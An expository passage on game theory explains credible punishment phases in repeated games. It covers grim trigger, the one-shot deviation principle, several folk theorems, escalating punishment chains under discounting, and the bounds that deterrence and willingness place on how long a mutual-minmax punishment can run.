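# How long to punish: credible punishment phases in repeated games

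## Repeated games, threats and credibility

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same decision round after round. Two firms that set prices every month are playing one, and so are two governments that decide every year whether to keep tariffs low. No court enforces their agreements. An agreement can still hold because each side sees what the other did and can respond in later rounds, so a breach now leads to future losses.

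A punishment phase is the set of rounds after a breach in which players take actions meant to lower the deviator's payoff. Its length matters because punishing often hurts the punishers too. If the phase is too short, the deviator still gains from the breach, but if it is too long, there may be nobody willing to carry it out. According to *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), a threat deters if it is credible and severe enough relative to the short-run gain. To be severe enough, the punishment must take from the deviator at least what the deviation gained (the deterrence condition). For the threat to be credible, every player must prefer carrying out the punishment to departing from it (the willingness condition).

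### The stage game and its payoffs

The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from Ray's *Repeated Games* (2006). The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

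Defecting gives a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of this stage game. Both players would be better off if they both cooperated and received 2 each, but in a single round each gains by defecting.

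Repetition does not help players cooperate if everyone knows which round is the last. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Refundable Deposits*. The last round is in effect a one-shot game, so both players defect. Since they will defect there whatever happened before, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Stage games with several Nash equilibria can be an exception, because players can let earlier behaviour determine which equilibrium they play at the end. The theory of punishment mostly concerns games without a known end, which it models as infinite.

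An infinite stream of payoffs needs a finite value. Each player gives a payoff one round later a weight δ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1; a higher δ means more patience. Magazinnik, in *Repeated Games*, lists reasons why later payoffs weigh less, among them impatience, inflation and the chance that the game ends. The average payoff of a stream u₀, u₁, u₂, … is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

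The factor (1 − δ) puts the sum on the same scale as a one-round payoff. A player who receives 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2. A player who receives 3 once and 1 in every later round has an average payoff of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ, which is 1.2 when δ is 0.9.

Which average payoffs could an agreement deliver? They have to be feasible, meaning that they are a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the cells. Players can reach a mixture of cells by taking turns or by following a public coin toss. They also have to be worth accepting, and here the benchmark is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible:

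minmax payoff of player i = min over the others' actions of (max over i's own actions of i's payoff).

No equilibrium of the repeated game gives any player less than their minmax payoff. As Ray explains, a player who knows the others' strategies can reply to them in every round and get at least that much. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 1, because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting and can get no more than 1 when the opponent defects. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minmax payoff. The feasible and individually rational payoff pairs of this game fill a four-sided area with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5).

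### Checking a strategy one departure at a time

A strategy in a repeated game assigns an action to every possible history of play, including histories that should never occur. Under grim trigger, the simplest example, a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. The agreed path is the play that the strategies prescribe while nobody deviates, in this case cooperation in every round.

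Nash equilibrium requires only that no player gain by leaving the agreed path, given the responses that the others' strategies prescribe. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, requires that no player gain by departing from their strategy after *any* history, so the requirement covers plans for punishment as well as plans for cooperation.

The one-shot deviation principle makes it easier to check whether a set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though there are infinitely many histories and a player could depart from their strategy in many rounds. With discounting, the strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player can gain, after any history, by departing in a single round and then conforming.

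The proof in *Repeated Games*, a lecture summary from the London School of Economics, starts with a player who gains from a plan of multiple departures. If the plan has finitely many, the player can undo the last one. If the gain disappears, that last departure was profitable by itself. If the gain survives, the plan is one departure shorter, and the player can repeat the step until a single profitable departure remains. Discounting reduces an infinite plan to a finite one. Far enough in the future, everything still to come is worth less than half the gain, so the player can drop those distant departures and still come out ahead. Without discounting, the principle can fail. For example, suppose one person chooses *a* or *b* forever and receives 1 if she chooses *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* gives her 0, and no single change improves that, although always choosing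 *a* would give her 1.

Applied to grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, the principle leaves two kinds of history to check.

1. Nobody has defected yet. Conforming gives an average payoff of 2. Defecting gives 3 now and 1 in every later round, an average of 3 − 2δ. Conforming is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2.
2. Somebody has defected. The strategies prescribe mutual defection forever, which pays 1 per round. A player who cooperates for one round gets 0 instead of 1, and later play stays the same. Nobody gains.

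So grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. For a general prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of a for mutual cooperation, b for mutual defection and c for defecting against a cooperator, Magazinnik derives the threshold (c − a)/(c − b), where the numerator is the one-round gain from defecting. In a tariff example with payoffs of 10 for free trade, 12 for protection against a free trader and 4 for a trade war, the threshold is 1/4.

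The second check can fail after a small change in wording. Suppose each player reacts only to the *other's* defections, not their own. The agreed path is as safe as before. But after player 1 has defected once, player 2's rule prescribes defection while player 1's rule still prescribes cooperation. If player 2 punishes, she gets 3 once and then 1 forever, whereas she can get 2 forever by overlooking the defection, so she punishes only if δ ≤ 1/2. Magazinnik concludes that this version is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2, but it fails there too because player 1 also has a reason to deviate. His rule prescribes cooperating for 0 against an opponent who is about to defect, when defecting would give him 1 and change nothing afterwards. This version is therefore a Nash equilibrium for every δ ≥ 1/2 but is not subgame perfect for any δ.

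### The Nash folk theorem

Grim trigger supports one outcome in one game, and the folk theorem generalizes the result. The theorem got its name because it began as folklore among game theorists, several of whom already believed in the 1950s that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), Aumann gave the idea a precise and general statement, with a proof, in 1959. The version with discounting is Theorem A in Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minmax payoff, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs if the players are patient enough.

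The proof is a threat. Set each player's minmax payoff to 0, and suppose for simplicity that a single combination of actions yields the target payoffs, vᵢ > 0 for player i. Everyone plays those actions until some player deviates. From then on the others hold the deviator to the minmax payoff forever. (If several players deviate at once, everyone ignores it, since Nash equilibrium concerns only departures by one player.) Let bᵢ be the highest payoff that player i can get in any single round. Deviating then brings an average of at most (1 − δ)bᵢ, because every later round pays at most 0. Conforming brings vᵢ. Conforming is therefore at least as good whenever

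δ ≥ 1 − vᵢ/bᵢ,

and since vᵢ is positive, some δ below 1 satisfies this for every player.

The weak step is the threat to punish forever. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves point out that once someone has deviated, the others may have no interest in carrying out the punishment. A small game that Ray takes from the economist Dilip Abreu illustrates the problem. Two firms each choose a low, medium or high output, and the price collapses if total output is large.

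| | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: medium | Firm 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm 1: medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **Firm 1: high** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms would like to agree on low output and earn 10 each. Either could cheat by producing the medium amount and earn 15. If firm 1 cheats, firm 2's harshest response is to produce the high amount, which leaves firm 1 with at most 0. If firm 1 expects that response forever, cheating earns it 15(1 − δ) on average. This is no more than 10 when δ is at least 1/3, so the agreement holds.

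After the cheating, firm 2 earns 7 per round while it produces the high amount against firm 1's low output. Switching to medium output would earn it 15. The strategies in the proof don't penalize that switch, so firm 2 gains by making it, in this round and in each one after. Firm 1 therefore has no reason to fear the punishment, because firm 2 would abandon it immediately.

None of this contradicts the theorem. In a Nash equilibrium nobody deviates, so the punishment never happens and what the punishers would lose by carrying it out is irrelevant. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences identifies this as the difference between Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection, where those losses do matter.

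### Friedman's answer: return to a stage-game equilibrium

In *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames* (1971), the economist James Friedman found a punishment that avoids the problem. "Supergame" is his word for an infinite sequence of ordinary games. He was interested in oligopoly, a market with few sellers who know that they will meet again in every period. The players keep to the agreed actions until someone deviates, and then play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round from then on.

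This threat is credible for a simple reason. In each punishment round every player is already giving a best reply to the others, so nobody gains in that round by doing something else. Nor does anybody gain later, because the players will go on with the same equilibrium whatever happens. By the one-shot deviation principle the punishment is itself a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Only the agreed path is left to check. Write fᵢ for player i's payoff from the agreed actions, dᵢ for the best one-round payoff from deviating, and wᵢ for the payoff in the stage-game equilibrium. The agreement holds if, for every player,

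fᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)dᵢ + δwᵢ.

Whenever fᵢ is larger than wᵢ, a high enough δ satisfies this. If the stage game has several Nash equilibria, the players can pick the one that is worst for whoever deviated. Salizzoni and colleagues call the result the Nash-threat folk theorem. Friedman did not present it as a theorem about credible threats. He argued that the usual notions of "threat" make no sense in games of this kind and preferred to speak of "temptation". Fudenberg and Maskin note that he was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium. His strategies are also subgame perfect, however.

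In some games, no punishment is harsher than Friedman's, which is to play the one-round equilibrium forever. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is an example, because mutual defection already holds both players to their minmax payoff of 1. Ray shows that when firms sell an identical product at the same constant unit cost and compete on price, their one-round equilibrium leaves every firm with zero profit, which is also the minmax payoff. With n firms, the threat of zero profit forever supports the monopoly price when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a δ of at least 1/2 and ten firms need at least 0.9, and no other punishment would lower these thresholds.

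In the quantity game, by contrast, the stage-game equilibrium is medium output by both firms. It gives each firm 7, well above the minmax payoff of 0, so reverting to it is a mild punishment. Firms must therefore be more patient to sustain the agreement on low output, which requires 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, or δ ≥ 5/8. Permanent minmaxing would require only δ ≥ 1/3 if the threat were credible.

The other is that some outcomes cannot be supported however patient the players are. Suppose the firms settle on low output for firm 1 and medium for firm 2, with payoffs of 3 and 15. Both payoffs exceed 0, so the Nash folk theorem covers the arrangement. But the punishment would give firm 1 a payoff of 7 per round, more than the 3 it earns by conforming, so it would not deter firm 1. Friedman's construction cannot support an outcome that is worse for some player than the equilibrium to which the players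 would return. Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of the Stackelberg outcome in a market with two firms, in which one firm produces as much as if it had moved first and the other chooses its best output given that amount.

To support such outcomes, or to hold less patient players to an agreement, the punishment has to push a deviator's payoff below what it would get in any stage-game equilibrium. In at least one round of the punishment, then, some player is not giving a best reply. That player gives up payoff in that round and will do so only if later play makes up for it. Threatening to punish firm 2 if it fails to punish firm 1 raises the same problem for whoever would have to carry out that threat. And if the punishment of firm 1 never ends, there are no later rounds in which firm 2 could be better off for having done its part. The play that follows the punishment therefore has to give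 firm 2 a reason to choose 7 today when it could have 15.

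## Why permanent and escalating punishments fail

A punisher may lose very little or a great deal by minmaxing an opponent, because it chooses its action without regard to its own payoff. In the quantity game, when firm 2 minmaxes firm 1, firm 2 earns 3 less per round than under the agreement and firm 1 earns 10 less. *Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025) gives a small game in which the punisher loses more than the victim.

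| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 6, 6 | 0, −1 |
| **Player 1: down** | 7, 1 | 0, −1 |

Suppose the players agree on up and left, for 6 each. Player 1 can gain 1 by choosing down. Player 2 can punish this only by choosing right, which leaves player 1 with 0 and player 2 with −1. Compared with the agreement, the deviator loses 6 per round and the punisher loses 7.

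If the strategies require player 2 to choose right forever after a deviation, she gets −1 in every round by complying and at least 1 in every round by going back to left. Adding more threats can't make her comply. Her minmax payoff is 1, because left always gives her at least that much, so the worst anyone can threaten her with is 1 in every round, which is still better than −1. A permanent punishment that holds the punisher below her own minmax payoff is therefore never part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are.

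A patient player values one round at −1 followed by 6 forever far more than 1 forever, so player 2 might accept a short punishment if refusing led to something worse.

### Punishing those who refuse to punish

The first general solution dates from 1976. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) recalls that he and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved it that year, that Ariel Rubinstein independently proved a similar result, and that both results were published only much later. Their theorem shows that when players do not discount future payoffs, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can deliver any payoffs that the Nash folk theorem covers. Fudenberg and Maskin sketch the strategies as follows.

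1. Everyone keeps to the agreed path until some player deviates.
2. The others then minmax the deviator, but only for long enough to wipe out the gain from the deviation. After that, everyone returns to the agreed path.
3. If one of the punishers fails to punish, the others minmax that player for long enough to make the failure unprofitable.
4. The same applies to anyone who fails to carry out a punishment under rule 3, to anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on without end.

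In the quantity game, this gives firm 2 a reason to choose 7 today when it could have 15. Suppose every punishment lasts one round, in which the punisher produces the high amount and the deviator the low amount. If firm 2 punishes, it gets 7 now and 10 in the next round. If it refuses, it gets 15 now and 0 in the next round, because firm 1 punishes it. After that, its payoffs are the same either way. Without discounting, punishing yields 17 over the two rounds, compared with 15 for refusing. With discounting, punishing is at least as good when 7 + 10δ ≥ 15, or δ ≥ 0.8. Firm 1 faces the same comparison when it has to punish firm 2, so one-round punishments are enough at every level.

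This requires more patience than Friedman's construction, which needs a δ of 5/8 for the same agreement. But rules of this kind can also support agreements that Friedman's cannot. For example, with three-round punishments and a δ of 0.95, they support the arrangement that pays only 3 to firm 1 and 15 to firm 2.

Aumann thinks that this kind of reasoning holds much of society together. In his example, a policeman stops a driver for speeding. The driver does not offer a bribe because she fears that the policeman will report it. The policeman would not accept one because he fears that she will report him. And she would report him because, if she didn't, he might turn her in for failing to do so.

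In practice the chain may be short. Aumann's lecture also describes a game between Rowena, who divides some money, and Colin, who can cancel the division. An even division gives each of them 10, and a greedy one gives Rowena 100 and Colin 1. If Colin cancels, both get 0. Rowena gains 90 by dividing greedily, so without discounting Colin has to cancel for nine rounds to wipe out her gain, which costs him 10 per round as well. If he refuses, Rowena punishes him by dividing greedily. She needs no threat to do this, because she would choose it in a single round anyway. The chain is a problem only when punishing hurts the punisher at every level.

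### Two ways to compare payoffs without discounting

Without discounting, the sum of an infinite stream of payoffs is usually infinite or undefined, so the theory needs another way to say which of two streams a player prefers. Aumann and Shapley used the long-run average. Rubinstein considered both this and the overtaking criterion, the subject of Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*. The definitions below follow Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*. Take two streams of payoffs, v₁, v₂, … and w₁, w₂, …, and let D(T) be the total lead of v over w after T rounds:

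D(T) = (v₁ − w₁) + (v₂ − w₂) + … + (v_T − w_T).

- Under the limit-of-means criterion, a player prefers v if D(T)/T, the average lead per round, stays above some positive number from some round on.
- Under the overtaking criterion, a player prefers v if D(T), the total lead, stays above some positive number from some round on.

A player with the overtaking criterion prefers the stream −1, 2, 0, 0, … to a stream of zeros because its total lead settles at 1. A player with the limit-of-means criterion is indifferent because the average lead shrinks towards zero. Under limit of means, nothing that happens in a finite number of rounds matters, so a player prefers any finite number of zeros followed by 1 forever to a single 1 followed by zeros. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 would accept up to 21 zeros but not 22. Osborne and Rubinstein admit that the limit-of-means property looks strange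 at first, but they suggest that some decision makers do put overwhelming weight on the long run, and give nationalist struggles as an example.

The criterion the players use determines how much of the construction they need. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a game in which punishing hurts player 1.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

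Both players agree to play A. Player 2 can gain 2 by switching to D, and player 1 can respond only by also choosing D, which holds player 2 to a payoff of 1 and leaves player 1 with 0. The punishment lasts two rounds, in which both players choose D, and then they return to A.

Under the limit-of-means criterion, a single gain of 2 does not change player 2's long-run average, so the punishment has to deter repeated deviations. If it lasted only one round, player 2 could alternate between 5 and 1 and average 3, the same as by keeping the agreement. With two rounds of punishment, the average falls to 7/3. Player 1 is willing to punish because punishing gives the stream 0, 0, 2, 2, … and refusing gives 1, 1, 2, 2, …, which have the same long-run average. Nobody has to punish a player who refuses to punish, so rules 3 and 4 are unnecessary.

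The general proof works in the same way. Let g be the largest amount that any player can gain in one round by deviating from any combination of actions, and let w and v be a player's agreed payoff and minmax payoff. If the agreed path repeats a single combination of actions, a punishment of m rounds is long enough when

g + mv ≤ mw

for every player. Some m satisfies this whenever w is larger than v. If the agreed path is a cycle of several combinations, the punishers wait until the end of the cycle before they begin, and g is multiplied by the length of the cycle. The wait makes the length easy to calculate, since a deviator could otherwise gain by cutting short a cycle whose remaining rounds paid badly.

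Under the overtaking criterion, the two rounds in which player 1 gets 0 matter. Player 1 prefers 1, 1, 2, 2, … to 0, 0, 2, 2, …, and so refuses to punish unless refusing has consequences. Rules 3 and 4 are now essential because they supply those consequences. Osborne and Rubinstein make the punishment for refusing depend on how many rounds the refused punishment still had to run. The longer and more painful it is to carry out a punishment, the more a player gains by refusing, and the longer the response has to be. In their game three rounds are enough, because player 1 gets a total of 4 over the next four rounds either by punishing (0, 0, 2 and 2) or by refusing (1 in each round).

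Rubinstein's *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* shows a related contrast for agreements that no group of players can gain by leaving together. Requiring the threats behind such agreements to be credible removes none of the possible payoffs under limit of means, but an example in the paper shows that credibility does make a difference under overtaking.

Results with discounting can depend on the exact value of δ, which every player would have to know. According to *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025), this led many game theorists, including Aumann, to favour undiscounted criteria. The paper argues that they gave up too much, since players who do not discount are not impatient at all, and it studies strategies that are optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. Fudenberg and Maskin raised a similar concern in 1986, writing that most economic agents are not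 completely patient, so the case without discounting is interesting as an approximation. The approximation is good only if strategies that work without discounting still work when δ is slightly below 1.

### A game in which every punishment must outlast the previous one

Fudenberg and Maskin's Example 2 shows that they may not. The labels C and D do not stand for cooperating and defecting here.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
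|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1: D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player does better by choosing C, whatever the other does. The only way to punish is to choose D, which holds the opponent to 0, the minmax payoff. When the opponent plays their best response, C, the punisher gets −2.

Suppose the players want to support an average payoff of 0.5 each. They can use a public coin toss to play C together with probability 3/4 and D together with probability 1/4, which gives each player 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A folk theorem has to cover this payoff because it is above the minmax payoff, even though both players would get 1 by always playing C. Friedman's construction doesn't work here because it punishes a deviator by returning to the one-round equilibrium, which gives each player 1 and would therefore reward the deviator.

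Without discounting, under the overtaking criterion, player 1 can gain 1 by playing C when the coin calls for D, getting 0 instead of −1. In each round of punishment, player 1 then loses the 0.5 they would have received on average on the agreed path, so two rounds cancel the gain.

For those two rounds player 2 has to accept −2. If she refuses at the start and plays C, she gets 1 in that round, and player 1 must then punish her. Eleven rounds are just enough, as a count over twelve rounds shows:

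- If player 2 punishes, she gets −2 twice and then 0.5 ten times, which adds up to 1.
- If she refuses, she gets 1 once and then 0 eleven times, which also adds up to 1.

Now player 1 has to be willing to spend 11 rounds at −2. By the same calculation, it takes 56 rounds of punishment to stop player 1 from refusing, and then 281 rounds to make player 2 carry out those 56. Each number is five times the previous one plus one. Punishments of 2, 11, 56 and 281 rounds only make the players indifferent. To make every deviation strictly unprofitable, they have to last at least 3, 17, 87 and 437 rounds.

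The factor of five comes from the payoffs. Compared with the agreed 0.5, a player loses 2.5 in each round of punishing and 0.5 in each round of being punished, so each round a player is asked to spend punishing must be backed by the threat of five rounds of being punished. For a general target ε between 0 and 1, the factor is (2 + ε)/ε, which is 21 for a target of 0.1 and still about 3 for a target close to 1.

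At the tenth level, the punishment for the target of 0.5 lasts about 4.4 million rounds. Without discounting, this length is not a problem, because a loss of 0.5 counts the same whenever it happens. The strategies therefore support 0.5 each under the overtaking criterion, and if everyone follows them, the punishment never happens.

### What discounting changes

Now let δ be 0.9 and measure payoffs as discounted sums from the round in which a player decides. Two rounds of punishment reduce player 1's payoff by 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.855, less than the gain of 1. A third round raises the loss to about 1.22, so the punishment has to last three rounds.

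Player 2 is supposed to carry out the three-round punishment of player 1. Three rounds at −2 are worth −2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −5.42 to her, and the 0.5 per round she gets afterward is worth 0.729 × 5, or about 3.65. Punishing is therefore worth about −1.8 in total. If she refuses, she gets 1 immediately. At worst, player 1 then minmaxes her forever, which gives her 0 per round, so refusing is worth at least 1. No punishment of player 2 is long enough to make her punish player 1. Player 1 can foresee this, so he has no reason to fear the three rounds.

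More patience postpones the failure. The table gives the shortest punishment that leaves no gain at each level.

| What the punishment is for | No discounting | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 leaves the agreed path | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 3 rounds |
| Player 2 refuses to punish that | 11 rounds | 18 rounds | no length is enough |
| Player 1 refuses to punish that | 56 rounds | 187 rounds | |
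| Player 2 refuses to punish that | 281 rounds | no length is enough | |

With δ at 0.99, the third punishment already has to last 187 rounds instead of 56, because many of its rounds are too distant to count for much. Nothing could then make player 2 accept a payoff of −2 in each of those rounds.

The same thing happens for every δ below 1, and a short argument shows why. When a player discounts, the next t rounds carry a share of 1 − δᵗ of the total weight of the future. With δ at 0.9, three rounds carry 27%, ten rounds 65% and twenty rounds 88%. Let s be the share for the punishment that a player is asked to carry out, and s′ the share for the punishment that she would suffer for refusing. In average payoffs, she is willing to punish only if

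εδs′ ≥ (2 + ε)s + (1 − ε)(1 − δ).

The left side is what she would lose by being punished, starting in the next round. The right side is what she saves by not punishing, plus what she gains in the round when she refuses. So s′ must be more than (2 + ε)/ε times s. For the target of 0.5, the share has to grow more than fivefold at every level. But a share can't exceed 100%, which is the share for a permanent punishment. With δ at 0.9, the share starts at 27%, so it would have to be above 135% at the second level. A δ closer to 1 makes the starting share smaller and allows a few more levels, but never all of them.

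Fudenberg and Maskin express this in terms of the patience each level requires. For the target of 0.5, deterring player 1's original deviation requires a discount factor δ above 2/3. Making player 2 willing to punish that deviation raises the minimum to about 0.938, and making player 1 willing to punish player 2 for not doing so raises it to about 0.988. The minimum approaches 1 with each further level. The strategies are an equilibrium only if every level holds, so they fail for every δ below 1. Aumann's lecture adds the condition that discount rates must be low when describing the 1976 result, but no positive discount rate is low enough for these strategies in this game.

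Making a punishment longer is a weak remedy because it adds rounds at the end, where they count least. With δ at 0.9, being minmaxed forever lowers player 2's total payoff by only 4.5 compared with the agreed path, and almost two thirds of that loss comes in the first ten rounds. Carrying out the three-round punishment lowers her payoff by about 6.8, and she takes that loss right away. Her opponent could always make the threat larger by adding rounds if there were no discounting, but discounting limits how large it can get, and in this game the loss from punishing already exceeds that limit at the second level.

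Not every game has this problem. In the quantity game, a player loses 3 in a round of punishing and 10 in a round of being punished, so the threat of a short punishment is enough to enforce another of the same length, and one round works at every level. Fudenberg and Maskin trace the failure in their example to the fact that punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim.

They also conclude that the escalation is avoidable. Under the 1976 rules, the length of a punishment depends on the whole chain of earlier refusals. Abreu had shown that players who discount lose nothing if a player who deviates faces the same punishment whatever happened before. In Example 2, patient players can support payoffs of 0.5 each by both playing D for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation and restarting the punishment if either departs from it.

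## How long a punishment may last between two players

The punishment that works in Example 2 is an instance of a general construction. Fudenberg and Maskin use this construction to prove that if two players discount the future but are patient enough, credible threats can support any payoffs that the Nash folk theorem covers (their Theorem 1).

The construction relies on mutual minmax, an action profile in which each player minmaxes the other. With two players such a profile always exists, because each player has an action that minmaxes the other and both can choose those actions in the same round. In the quantity game, mutual minmax means high output by both firms, which gives each a payoff of −15. In Example 2, both players choose D and each gets −1.

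The strategies have three rules.

1. Both players keep to the agreed path until one of them deviates.
2. After a deviation by either player, both play mutual minmax for L rounds and then return to the agreed path.
3. If either player departs from mutual minmax during those rounds, the punishment begins again from its first round.

Rule 3, the restart rule, replaces the endless chain of punishments in the 1976 strategies with a single punishment that covers every offence, including a refusal to punish.

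The deviator also now has to take part in the punishment, by playing an action that hurts both players, instead of choosing the best reply to it. The best reply would bring the minmax payoff, which is usually more than the payoff from taking part. But the agreement resumes only after L rounds in a row without a departure, so a player who refuses gets a better payoff in that round and delays the return by one round. If the agreement is valuable enough and the return is close enough, it is better to submit. The other player faces the same choice and has the same reason to take part.

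### The shortest and the longest punishment

Each player's minmax payoff is normalized to 0. A player gets v per round on the agreed path, at most b in a round by deviating from it, and −c in a round when both players minmax each other. Here c is at least 0, because a player who is being minmaxed gets at most 0. By the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to compare conforming with a single deviation, both on the agreed path and during the punishment.

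On the agreed path, the comparison looks like this:

| | Now | Next L rounds | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the agreement** | v | v | v |
| **Deviate once** | b | −c | v |

The deviator gains b − v now and loses v + c in each of the next L rounds. Deviating does not pay if

(δ + δ² + … + δᴸ)(v + c) ≥ b − v.

This is the deterrence condition. Every extra round adds a term to the left side, so the condition sets a minimum length.

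In the first round of a punishment, a player compares these payoffs:

| | Now | Next L − 1 rounds | The round after those | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take part** | −c | −c | v | v |
| **Refuse once** | at most 0 | −c | −c | v |

Refusing saves c now. It costs v + c in the round, L rounds from now, when the agreement would otherwise have resumed. Taking part is at least as good if δᴸ(v + c) ≥ c, or

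δᴸ ≥ c/(c + v).

This is the willingness condition. Since δᴸ shrinks as L grows, the condition sets a maximum length, which is the largest whole number no greater than ln(1 + v/c)/ln(1/δ). A larger temptation b raises the minimum length but does not change the maximum.

Only the first round of the punishment needs checking, because a player who is willing to begin the punishment is also willing to finish it. Refusing in a later round restarts the punishment, so the rounds already served no longer count. With k rounds left, a player who refuses still saves only c but loses (δᵏ + … + δᴸ)(v + c), which is at least as much as they would lose by refusing in the first round.

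Greater patience makes both conditions easier to meet, so a length that works for one δ works for every higher δ. Is there always a length that satisfies both at once? Fudenberg and Maskin show that there is if the players are patient enough. Their argument looks at a single number, the average payoff p that a player expects when a punishment begins:

p = −c(1 − δᴸ) + vδᴸ.

The willingness condition is the same as p ≥ 0, because a player can always get 0 by refusing in every round. The deterrence condition is the same as (1 − δ)b + δp ≤ v. When δ is close to 1, one round of punishment leaves p only slightly below v, and each further round lowers it by another small amount. Adding rounds one at a time therefore makes p low enough to deter before it falls below 0.

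No punishment can deter a deviation if (1 − δ)b is larger than v, because even a p of 0 is too high. This is the case when δ is below 1 − v/b, the threshold for permanent minmaxing in the proof of the Nash folk theorem. A credible punishment can't work below that threshold, but it may work at a δ only slightly above it.

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that players can observe the probabilities with which others choose their actions, as well as the actions themselves. This matters because in some games the harshest way to punish an opponent is to choose at random, since the opponent could exploit any predictable choice. If the probabilities were hidden, a punisher could favour the action that gives them the highest payoff and claim that it came up by chance. Fudenberg and Maskin remove this assumption later in their paper by making the punishers' future rewards depend on the actions they took.

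### A game with an action for punishing

The following symmetric game shows both limits at work. Players can cooperate (C), defect (D) or punish (P).

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1: D** | 10, −10 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **Player 1: P** | 0, −3 | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

D is the best reply to every action, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Playing P holds the opponent to the minmax payoff of 0, and mutual minmax gives each player −2. The players want to agree on C, so v = 2, b = 10 and c = 2.

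A deviator gains 8 and then loses 4 in each round of punishment, so the deterrence condition is δ + … + δᴸ ≥ 2. The willingness condition is δᴸ ≥ 1/2. When δ = 0.9, these conditions give the following results.

| L | δ + … + δᴸ (at least 2) | δᴸ (at least 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | too short |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.81 | too short |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.73 | works |
| 4 | 3.10 | 0.66 | works |
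| 5 | 3.69 | 0.59 | works |
| 6 | 4.22 | 0.53 | works |
| 7 | 4.70 | 0.48 | too long |

In the first round of the three-round punishment, a player can gain 2 by switching from P to D, but loses 0.729 × 4, or about 2.9, because the switch delays the return to cooperation. The player would lose about 6.2 by switching with two rounds left, and about 9.8 with one round left, because the player would have to serve all three rounds again.

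With seven rounds, the delay lowers a player's payoff by only about 1.9, less than the 2 that the player avoids losing by refusing. Refusing restarts the punishment, so the player faces the same choice in the next round and refuses again. Seven rounds of P would be a strong deterrent if the players believed they would be carried out, but neither player would play P even in the first round.

With δ at 0.8, no length works, because deterrence requires at least four rounds and willingness allows at most three. As patience increases, the minimum falls to three rounds and stays there, because two rounds reduce a deviator's payoff by less than 8 for any δ below 1. The maximum grows quickly, from 4 rounds at a δ of 0.85 to 13 at 0.95 and 68 at 0.99. In this game c equals v, so the maximum is the time it takes for a future payoff to lose half its weight.

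The table below turns the calculation around and shows how patient the players have to be for a given length.

| L | δ needed for deterrence | δ needed for willingness | Lowest workable δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.707 | none below 1 |
| 3 | 0.811 | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| 4 | 0.741 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 6 | 0.692 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| forever | 0.667 | 1 | none below 1 |

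Three rounds is the best length for the least patient players. From four rounds on, deterrence is no longer the problem, and each added round only makes players less willing to take part in the punishment. A permanent punishment with P never works, because each player would get −2 in every round but could get 0 by playing D.

The players can also use Friedman's punishment, responding to a deviation by playing D forever. Cooperation then needs 2 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + δ, or a δ of at least 8/9, about 0.889. Players with a δ between 0.811 and 0.889 can cooperate under the threat of three rounds of P but not under the threat of mutual defection forever. No threat could support cooperation if δ were below 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The three-round punishment needs a δ only about 0.011 above that minimum, and letting a public coin toss decide when the punishment ends can eliminate the difference.

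### Why the punishment has to restart

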